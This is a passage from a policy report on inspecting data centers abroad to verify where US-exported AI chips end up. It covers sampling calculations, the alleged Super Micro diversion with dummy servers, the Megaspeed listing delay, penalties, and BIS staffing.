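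The inspectors compare the results with the builder's list and with records of any later sales or repairs. They check all eight GPUs in each sampled server, because someone could remove two GPUs from each server and leave it running. They also look up any unexpected serial number. If the number belongs to a server that another company bought, the operator may have borrowed the hardware.

Interviews can uncover problems that checking the machines misses. The inspectors talk to the manager and the technicians separately, asking them the same questions, such as who unloaded the servers and when a GPU last failed. At the failure rate in the supercomputer study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 7,200 GPUs would replace about 32 a year. A technician who has supposedly worked there for a year but cannot remember any replacements has probably not been looking after 7,200 GPUs. The landlord,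 the guards and the trucking company are also worth interviewing because they have less reason to protect the operator.

### Keeping the evidence

After an end-use check, a BIS specialist has five days to record the results and recommend a rating. A supervisor then decides the final rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" means there are signs that it is not, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check.

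The auditors reviewed 157 of these checks and found that 111 files, or 71 percent, lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. When the auditors asked for the missing documents, specialists produced some for 79 of the checks. For seven checks, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. BIS guidance required the trip report to be on file but did not explicitly require the evidence behind it, so supervisors sometimes decided the rating without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping records.

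The auditors reviewed every unfavorable and unverified check related to Russia and Belarus but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, chosen by judgment rather than at random, so the 71 percent figure does not describe all BIS checks. The missing evidence is still a serious problem because the files they reviewed were the cases most likely to lead to a penalty, and a company that contests a penalty will ask what the officer saw.

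For AI chips, the evidence behind a favorable rating could be just as valuable. Suppose inspectors see the same 40 servers at a data center in Johor in March and at another in Batam in June, and both sites pass. If both files contain the serial numbers and signed responses, a computer can find the match in seconds. If the files contain only "all equipment present", no one can detect the duplication from them. Inspectors should upload the readings and photographs the same day, along with the list of servers the laptop picked and the names of the people they interviewed.

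### The Super Micro case

A criminal case in New York shows what inspectors may face. A Justice Department press release from March 2026, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the charges against three people associated with the server builder Super Micro. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". One has since pleaded guilty, but no jury has heard the evidence, and the account below is what prosecutors allege.

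Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if they were for the firm's own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

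As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, also drawing on the indictment, reports that one auditor did not go to the warehouse, but received Sun's photos and videos of the servers while enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

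The servers in the pictures were non-working replicas. Prosecutors say the group set up thousands of them where Company-1 claimed to store its servers, including at a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. In December, the Commerce Department sent an officer to do a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and repacked them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun also lied to the officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

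Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that could produce documents useful to the defense (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court.

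Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it said that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Singapore is investigating too. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November of limited cooperation from the company, which says it has been responsive.

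### Which checks would have exposed the dummies

If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the servers and scanned their stickers would have found nothing wrong, because the stickers carried the serial numbers from the sales records. The inspector would have needed to switch on only one replica to discover that it was fake.

Servers in a warehouse are harder to test than servers in a data center, because a warehouse may not have the power to run them. But starting a server without running any work on it takes much less than the 10 kilowatts it draws at full load, so inspectors could bring a portable power supply. They could also have a few servers driven to a nearby data center and ride along in the truck, or open the servers and look for the GPUs. Even weighing a server would help, since a real one with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, although a smuggler who expected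 this check could add scrap metal to a fake.

The inspectors would have needed to test only a few servers properly to detect the alleged deception. If nine out of ten were replicas, testing two at random would have found at least one replica 99 percent of the time.

Other checks that need no technical equipment could also have raised suspicion. AI servers lose value quickly, so it makes little sense for a company to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them in boxes for months. A call to the data center named in the leases might have shown that Company-1 had no room there. An inspector who asked for the previous two weeks of camera recordings might have seen the hair dryer.

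The auditor who accepted photos and videos made the smugglers' job much easier. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video walkthroughs as a cheaper substitute for visits, but warn that they are easier to stage and that AI can now generate a false feed. Live video, with the inspector directing the camera, would be better than a recording, but it could still show a row of convincing dummies.

The firm under inspection should also have no say in who inspects it, whether the inspector is an official or an accredited private auditor. In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabeled chips and telling them to hide that the chips were going to China.

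### How many servers to test

Suppose a site should have N servers, of which d are missing or fake, and the inspectors test n of them at random. The chance that they find at least one bad server is

1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(N, n) counts every sample the inspectors could draw, and C(N − d, n) counts the samples that contain only good servers. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing the problem altogether.

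At a large site, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If 5 percent of the servers are bad, each test has a 95 percent chance of landing on a good one. The chance that 59 tests all land on good servers is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5 percent, so 59 tests find at least one bad server about 95 percent of the time. If 10 percent are bad, 29 tests are enough for the same chance.

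The table shows how many servers inspectors must test for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

| Servers at the site | 1 percent bad | 5 percent bad | 10 percent bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 25 |
| 900 | 254 | 57 | 28 |
| Very many | 299 | 59 | 29 |

Once a site has several hundred servers, its size has little effect on how many tests the inspectors need. A site with 10,000 servers needs hardly more tests than one with 900, so inspecting a few large sites is much more efficient than inspecting many small ones. At a site with 100 servers, the inspectors may as well test them all.

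The chance of finding a bad server depends heavily on the share of servers that are bad. In the data center near Kuala Lumpur, 5 percent is 45 servers, which hold 360 GPUs and cost at least $9 million. If the operator had replaced only nine servers with dummies, the inspectors' 57 tests would have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one. That may be acceptable, because nine servers are of little use to a military or an AI lab, and few operators with 900 servers would accept an almost even chance of getting caught to divert nine. If the nine servers were missing rather than replaced, inspectors would discover it in the full count.

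If one server in the sample fails inspection, the inspectors should test every server, if necessary by staying a few more days and asking the operator not to move anything out of the building. A single failure does not prove that the operator is a smuggler, since somebody may have mislaid a repair order.

A 2024 investigation at Super Micro sampled far too few transactions. Led by a board member, it reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. The alleged smuggling was already under way at the time, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. If a tenth of all transactions were bad, investigators who picked 11 at random and judged each one correctly would still have had a 31 percent chance of missing the problem.

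### How many sites to visit

An agency also has to decide how many visits to make across the whole trade. BIS has no published answer for its own checks. The auditors recommended that it work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary number would push staff to rush visits to meet it. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual plan.

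Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This assumes that inspectors visit larger sites more often. On each visit, they would count the servers and examine a few at random.

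The proposal's summary gives this result without showing the calculation. The simple model below produces the same number, but IAPS may have used different assumptions.

Suppose the inspectors choose a site at random for each visit, so that some sites get several visits in six months and others get none. If the average is v visits per site, the chance that a particular site gets none is about e^(−v), where e is roughly 2.718. For a 95 percent chance of at least one visit, e^(−v) has to be 0.05, which makes v equal to ln 20, or about 3. Then:

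Visits in six months: 70 × 6 = 420

Sites covered: 420 ÷ 3 = 140

Chips per site: 1,000,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 7,100

So the IAPS figure makes sense if the million chips are in about 140 data centers, each roughly as large as the one near Kuala Lumpur, and if inspectors detect the diversion every time they visit a site with diverted chips.

If inspectors went to each site exactly once every six months, 420 sites would need only 420 visits instead of three per site, but operators would know when the next visit was due. An agency could combine random and scheduled inspections by choosing most visits at random and adding one for any site that has not been inspected for a year.

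### Small sites, warnings and fakes

The estimate looks much worse if the chips are spread over more sites or if inspectors can be fooled, as the table shows for the reconstructed model. "Half of visits fail" means that an inspector who visits a site with diverted chips has a 50% chance of noticing the diversion.

| A million chips in | Chance of detection within six months, with 70 visits a month | Visits a month needed for 95 percent |
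|---|---|---|
| 140 sites, every visit works | 95 percent | 70 |
| 140 sites, half of visits fail | 78 percent | 140 |
| 1,000 sites, every visit works | 34 percent | 500 |
| 1,000 sites, half of visits fail | 19 percent | 1,000 |

In reality, some sites are huge and many are small, so IAPS would inspect the larger ones more often. Suppose half of the chips are in 20 sites with 25,000 each and the other half are in 1,000 sites with 500 each. Three visits to each large site take 60 of the 420 visits. The other 360 give each small site about a 30 percent chance of a visit. A chip picked at random from the million then has about a 63 percent chance of detection.

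But smugglers would choose the small sites rather than pick chips at random, and at those sites they have a 70 percent chance of avoiding a visit for six months. The average for all chips therefore makes the system look better than it is, so an agency should also work out the figure for the sites it visits least.

Some of the small sites would be easier to inspect than the model suggests. A colocation center may house the servers of ten companies, and inspectors could check all of them in one trip. Location checks could also clear many honest small owners without a visit.

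A visit might fail if the company knows about it in advance. With a week's warning, it could borrow servers or set up replicas, as Company-1 allegedly did before the Commerce Department's visit. That is enough time to fool inspectors who only count servers and read stickers. Notice does much less harm if inspectors test the GPUs, because a borrowed server has the wrong serial numbers and a replica cannot produce a cryptographic signature.

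The table overstates how much repeat visits help detect staged stock, because it assumes each visit has an independent chance of success. Dummies that fool one inspector who reads only the stickers will probably fool the next one too. If every inspector had read only the stickers at Company-1's warehouse, 100 visits would have been no better than one. An agency with a limited budget should therefore include a proper test in its visits before adding more visits.

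The estimated cost raises doubts about how thorough IAPS expects the visits to be. At $2.5 million a year for a million chips, the 840 annual visits would cost about $3,000 each. That would barely pay two inspectors for two days and would not cover their flights. IAPS expects competition between private auditors to lower costs. A local auditor with good software could work quickly, but a short visit is more likely to miss a well-prepared fake.

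Avellar and Grunewald are more cautious about routine visits, describing on-site inspections as effective but expensive, and best for high-risk exports. The two proposals differ less than they seem to, because IAPS would have importers hire the auditors, whereas BIS pays for its own visits. BIS carried out 2,988 end-use checks on all kinds of goods in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. Inspecting two million AI chips at the rate IAPS proposes would take more visits than that.

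Six months is also a long time in this trade. Company-1's purchases averaged about $625 million every six months, and prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million left for China in a few weeks. An inspector who arrived half a year later would have been too late to stop those shipments, though in time to prevent the next order. For a new customer with a large order, the first visit should come within a few weeks of the first delivery, and the seller should hold back the rest of the order until the inspectors have tested some of the servers. The delay would inconvenience an honest start-up, but it would usually be short compared with the time it takes to build a data center.

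BIS has a point about arbitrary targets, since an official who has to complete 70 visits a month can do so by choosing easy sites and leaving early. A target for the share of diversions that inspectors detect would be harder to game, and the agency could measure that share with the help of a few cooperative data centers. It could ask each to replace 5 percent of its servers with dummies, then send in a team that hasn't been told. If half of the teams miss the dummies, the agency should improve its inspection tests before adding visits.

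## Acting on what an inspection finds

If inspectors find that 40 servers are missing, someone has to act on their report to stop the firm from buying more. ATF can revoke a gun dealer's license, but a foreign chip buyer usually has no license to lose, so BIS works mainly by cutting off its supplies. Both agencies have responses ranging from mild to severe, but auditors found that both often failed to use them.

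### From a report of violations to revocation

When ATF investigators find violations at a gun shop, they give the dealer a report listing them. The dealer corrects what it can and keeps trading. For more serious or repeated violations, ATF sends a warning letter or calls the dealer to a warning conference, where ATF managers go through the problems in person. Neither carries a fine, because ATF cannot fine dealers for most violations.

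Warnings matter mainly because they make it easier to revoke a license later. ATF can revoke a gun dealer's license only for a willful violation, which courts take to mean that the dealer knew the rule and disregarded it or was plainly indifferent to it. A dealer already warned about missing background checks can hardly claim ignorance the next time.

Revocation puts a dealer out of the gun business, although the dealer can ask ATF for a hearing and then go to federal court. ATF has few options between a warning and revocation, so it sometimes settles. From fiscal 2018 to 2021, it made 30 agreements that let dealers keep their licenses in return for steps such as closing temporarily or accepting extra inspections. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that ATF had no system for tracking these dealers and did not consistently check that they kept their promises.

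ATF recommended revoking a license after 589 of the 111,077 compliance inspections it completed between October 2010 and February 2022, or 0.53 percent. Many inspections find nothing wrong or only careless paperwork, so the low rate is not in itself a failure. A low rate is much harder to defend for the 214 dealers who had repeatedly sold guns to people barred from having them. Under ATF policy, revocation was the appropriate outcome, but ATF recommended it in only 15 of these cases, or 7 percent.

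The auditors had inspection data but not the circumstances of each case, so some of the other 199 dealers may have made honest mistakes. But the auditors also found no clear link in the data between the number or seriousness of violations and ATF's response. ATF also did not complete 56 percent of its planned recall inspections, which are return visits to dealers who had been unable or unwilling to fix serious problems.

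### What BIS can do to a foreign buyer

If an end-use check is rated favorable, BIS closes the case. If it is rated unfavorable, a BIS specialist has to open an investigative lead and put the buyer on an internal watch list. If the officer could not complete the check, the buyer is rated unverified and also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the public Unverified List. The table shows how the possible responses affect the buyer.

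| Response | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|
| Watch list | BIS looks more closely at license applications that involve the buyer |
| Unverified List | Exporters cannot use license exceptions, and need a signed statement from the buyer even for goods that require no license |
| Entity List | Exporters need a license for the goods named in the buyer's entry, often everything under the EAR, and BIS usually refuses |
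| Administrative penalty | A fine, a ban on receiving US exports, or both |
| Prosecution | A fine and, for individuals, prison |

The watch list is the weakest of these because it works only when someone applies for a license. A watch-listed company in Osaka could still buy servers from a Tokyo reseller if the sale needed no license. The reseller would not know that BIS had doubts about the company, whereas the Unverified List warns sellers.

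Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can also act when a foreign government blocks a check. It can put the buyer on the Unverified List if the government has not allowed the check within 60 days, and start moving the buyer to the Entity List after another 60. A shell company that bought AI chips could disappear within those four months, but the deadlines give the host government a reason to cooperate.

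A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to a 2024 notice in the Federal Register, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A company listed by mistake may therefore have great trouble getting off the list.

### Bad ratings without consequences

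The Commerce OIG also reviewed how BIS followed up on the 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified ratings from its 676 Russia and Belarus checks. Specialists should have opened an investigative lead for each unfavorable check, but seven had none.

BIS told the auditors that it should put a buyer on the watch list within days of closing a check. It did so promptly for only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. It took between two months and 706 days for another 53, and never listed the buyers in the remaining 15. Specialists added 19 of the buyers only after the auditors asked about them.

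BIS put only eight of the 94 on the Unverified List, and specialists admitted that they should have nominated 19 others. One of the companies looked much as a shell company set up to buy AI chips would: it had not answered BIS's request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

BIS blamed the missing steps on staff turnover and a heavy workload after the new Russia sanctions. Both explanations are believable, but the steps were quick compared with the visits themselves. A chip agency could have its case system add a buyer to the watch list as soon as an officer reports a failed check, so that the buyer stays listed if staff forget to follow up. A supervisor could remove the buyer only by recording a reason.

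Formal penalties take much longer. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and had closed only seven. According to the auditors, a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. A fine imposed after that long comes too late to stop a smuggler's next shipment.

### How large a fine has to be

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose an administrative fine of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. For 40 servers worth $8 million, the highest administrative fine would be $16 million.

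That sounds severe, but a smuggler will also consider how likely it is to have to pay. Suppose it makes a profit of $4 million on the 40 servers, and BIS catches and fines one such shipment in five (both figures are illustrative):

Average fine per shipment: $16 million ÷ 5 = $3.2 million

Average gain per shipment: $4 million − $3.2 million = $0.8 million

Even if BIS always imposed the maximum fine, smuggling would be profitable unless BIS caught more than one shipment in four. This calculation leaves out prison and seized servers, which would discourage many people, but it also assumes that the smuggler can pay. Raising the fine from $1 million to $16 million would not deter a shell company with no assets.

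Companies with a business to protect usually settle for less than the maximum penalty. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licenses. The penalty was very large by BIS's standards, but only about 27 percent of the value of the sales. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) mentions a more recent BIS penalty of $36 million against the German company Bosch.

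The Trump administration claims to have become much tougher on export control violations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reports an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties over the Biden administration, and 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations, including the Super Micro case. It gives no dollar amounts for the penalties. One or two big settlements could account for most of the increase, so the increase is weak evidence that an ordinary smuggler now faces a greater risk.

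### Zero tolerance

The Biden administration tried to make penalties for gun dealers more certain. From 2021, ATF would normally revoke a dealer's license for a single willful violation of five kinds:

- selling a gun to a prohibited person
- failing to run a required background check
- falsifying records
- failing to respond to a trace request
- refusing to let ATF inspect.

In the period the auditors studied, ATF recommended an average of 52 license revocations a year. Actual revocations later rose to about 90 in fiscal 2022 and more than 150 in fiscal 2023. Still, fewer than 2 percent of inspections led to revocation, so the "zero tolerance" policy was less harsh for most dealers than its name suggests.

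The best argument for the policy is that when officials could decide each case as they liked, nearly all the dealers who had repeatedly sold guns to prohibited people kept their licenses. A fixed rule is also fairer in that two dealers who do the same thing get the same penalty. Since ATF visits most dealers only once in many years, a mild penalty would hardly deter a dishonest one.

Gun dealers and their trade groups objected that ATF was closing family businesses over clerical errors. The five violations are serious, but an honest shop can commit some of them by accident, for example if a clerk forgets that a background check has expired. If this happens once in 5,000 sales, a shop with 5,000 sales a year has a 63 percent chance of at least one such mistake each year, while a shop with 50 has a 1 percent chance. The policy applied only to willful violations, but ATF can treat a repeated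 mistake as willful if it has warned the dealer before. A strict rule therefore puts large shops at greater risk even if they are just as careful.

Strict penalties can also discourage firms from reporting their own problems. ATF learns about many missing guns only because dealers report them, and a dealer that expects to lose its license may prefer to alter its records. The chip trade would have the same problem. BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations, and under its guidelines the penalty for those that do generally starts at about half the usual amount. But a company that expected to go on the Entity List anyway would have no reason to come forward.

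When ATF returned to case-by-case decisions in May 2025, it said dealers who had lost their licenses under zero tolerance could apply again. The fiscal 2025 figures are little help in judging the effect, because the new policy covered only the last five months of that year and ATF made about 1,200 fewer inspections than the year before.

For AI chips, it would make sense to be strict about deception and more lenient about mistakes. A reseller that shows inspectors dummy servers, forges a lease or refuses to open its warehouse should lose access to new chips, even if few chips are missing. One that discovers a bad sale itself and reports it within days should face a much smaller penalty than one that waits for inspectors to find it. If serial numbers are missing from the records, the agency could set a deadline for correcting them and fine the reseller if it misses the deadline. Such fines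 would give a chip agency an intermediate penalty, which ATF mostly lacks.

### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how long the US government can take to act after a visit. The first four rows of the timeline come from the joint statement of November 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
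| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singapore police make an end-use check and interview the chief executive, Alice Huang |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

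The listing came 17 months after the check. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that diversion had taken place. Suppliers now need a license to send the seven companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Neither the joint statement nor the listing announced charges against Megaspeed, and Bot Mutiny found no reports of any by November 24. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

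It is unclear how many chips Megaspeed bought during those 17 months. Infobae's *Caso Nvidia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025, but does not give the share that arrived after June. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's cutoff, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). But Cotton (2025), a letter from the senator to Commerce, describes a press report that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer. Both could be true if Megaspeed kept buying from server builders or resellers.

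Nvidia's "no sell" list was a weak substitute for a government order because it was private. A reseller checking Megaspeed against the public lists would have found nothing. McGuire also asked whether Nvidia's list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, which the joint statement did not specify. The Entity List is public, so every seller can see that it includes Speedmatrix.

(Cotton's letter asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, more than nine months after it had started to do so. Investigators have good reasons for secrecy, but a public listing would have answered the senator's question.)

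### Seventeen months of delay

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Commerce for the delay. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, she accused the department of resisting warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense Departments over many months (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). She also objected that it had suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials, which she said let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips. She later said the listing "does not absolve Commerce from answering to Congress" (CNA, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*).

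The suspension may simply have been meant to protect a criminal investigation. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* notes that the Justice Department had asked Commerce to hand over the case for one, and regulators often pause their own work to avoid disturbing a prosecution. But that doesn't explain why Commerce didn't cut off Megaspeed's supply, since there was little secrecy left to protect once BIS agents had interviewed the chief executive.

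Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed Commerce. He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing for months, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*. Three of those four can sit on the committee that decides listings by majority vote, so they could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. The most likely explanation for the delay is that Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes the list, can hold up a listing that most of the other members want.

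The delay extended beyond Megaspeed. The United States added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. The administration was putting off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, reportedly for fear of raising tensions with China. Better inspections would not have helped much during that period, because the government was not using its strongest response to their findings.

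### Stopping sales while the case is open

BIS can issue a temporary denial order against a company without waiting for a conviction or putting it on the Entity List. The order bans exports to the company for up to 180 days, and BIS can issue it if it finds this necessary to prevent an imminent violation. BIS does not have to hear the company before issuing the order, and can renew it. In the Megaspeed case, BIS reportedly imposed no interim ban.

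A chip agency could use a shorter hold that covers only new AI chips. If inspectors found servers missing or could not get into the building, all suppliers would have to stop delivering these chips to the firm and its subsidiaries for 60 days. Including the subsidiaries matters because the United States has suspended its rule on majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies until January 10, 2027. Until then, a new Megaspeed subsidiary under another name would not automatically fall under the listing.

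A hold would sometimes hurt honest firms. A cloud provider that had borrowed $100 million at 10 percent interest to pay for servers would owe about $1.7 million in interest over 60 days and lose the rental income from the servers. Its customers would suffer too. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, one of the seven listed companies, had paid Megaspeed and others around $4.2 billion in advance for computing power, according to CNA's source. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

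The agency should therefore tell the firm what the inspectors found, and end the hold early if the firm produces the missing servers or a convincing record of where they went. If it does not, the hold should expire after 60 days unless a senior official renews it with written reasons. The deadline would protect an honest firm from an indefinite ban and force the agency to decide what to do about a dishonest one.

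## Who should do the inspecting

A firm can lose its chip supply because of a single inspection report, so the choice of inspector matters. The United States could send its own officials, rely on the chipmaker, accredit private auditors or ask the host country's authorities to inspect. The table compares these options for chips abroad.

| | BIS | Manufacturer | Accredited auditor | Host country |
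|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs the host's consent | Through contracts and software | Through contracts, within local law | Can search under its own law |
| Skill | Knows smuggling, short of chip specialists | Knows the hardware best | Varies, but BIS can test it | Varies widely |
| Independence | No stake in the sale, but open to political pressure | Profits from the sale | Depends on who hires and pays | May want to protect local investment |
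| Who pays | US taxpayers | The manufacturer, then its customers | Chip buyers | Local taxpayers |
| Growth with the market | Only if Congress adds money | Yes | Yes, if enough firms enter | Depends on the government |

### Eleven officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made about 1,500 end-use checks a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress* puts the number at 1,840 in fiscal 2025, in 73 countries. All but 54 took place after shipment. BIS export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them.

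BIS has very few of these officers. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number at 11, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Grunewald notes that one covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

If 11 officers made 88 percent of the checks, each made about 147 in the year, or roughly three a week. ATF's investigators average 12 compliance inspections a year. The difference suggests that most end-use checks are short visits about one shipment, since an officer who makes three a week in several countries has no time to test 57 servers. Even at that pace, the officer for Southeast Asia could cover only about 175,000 chips at the inspection rate IAPS recommends, and only by checking no other goods.

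GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS used most of the recent increases for other work, namely the Russia controls and a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Most of the increase would go to enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the head of BIS, gives these figures:

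| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The count of 25 officials abroad may include unfilled posts or staff other than export control officers, which would explain why it is higher than 11. BIS's ambitions have also grown quickly. In June 2025 Kessler wanted 30 export control officers, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

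Even 65 officials would not be enough to inspect the chip trade thoroughly. If each pair of officials could make 50 careful visits a year to large data centers, all 65 could make about 1,600. At the IAPS rate, that would be enough for roughly two million chips if the officials did nothing else. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, so BIS would soon need more officials.

More officers would also produce more reports, and BIS has struggled to manage the ones it already has. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS managers learned about the problem from the auditors because the case system cannot send reminders about overdue checks.

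The Commerce Department is also short of experienced staff. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left in 18 months, including experts on chips and diversion, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Replacing them may be expensive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap overstates the problem for chip inspections, which need people who can test a server and read a company's accounts, few of whom could get a job designing frontier models.

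### Political pressure on BIS

Government inspectors don't profit from chip sales, but their superiors may want the sales to go ahead. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement work, who say that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. Investigators reportedly grew so frustrated that they took some cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls any allegation that Lutnick interfered "completely false".

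The four sources are anonymous, and officials often disagree about which cases deserve attention. But the sources' account fits the long gap in additions to the Entity List. On November 20, 2026, Commerce's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips, and that review may settle some of the dispute.

Commerce can also reassign the investigators. According to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), The Atlantic reported that Commerce had assigned BIS agents to guard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. Commerce said the assignments were temporary and cited serious threats against him. Three or four agents is a small share of BIS's total, which is fewer than 200, but it would be a large share of the dozen or so who work abroad.

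One protection would be to send the report on every failed inspection to the Justice Department and the inspector general on the day the officer files it. Commerce could still decide against a penalty, but it could not hide the report.

### The power to enter in the United States

The Fourth Amendment ordinarily requires officials to get a warrant before searching a business without its consent. The Supreme Court has made an exception for a few "closely regulated" trades, including gun dealing.

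In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a locked storeroom at a pawnshop whose owner was licensed to sell sporting weapons. A federal agent had asked the owner to open the storeroom and found two sawed-off rifles that he had no license to possess. The Court reasoned that inspections had to be unannounced because dealers could otherwise hide their guns, and that anyone who takes a gun license knows that inspections come with it.

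*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about police who found stolen vehicles in a Brooklyn junkyard, set out three conditions for searching a closely regulated business without a warrant:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must give owners fair notice that inspections will happen, and must limit when, where and what officials may search.

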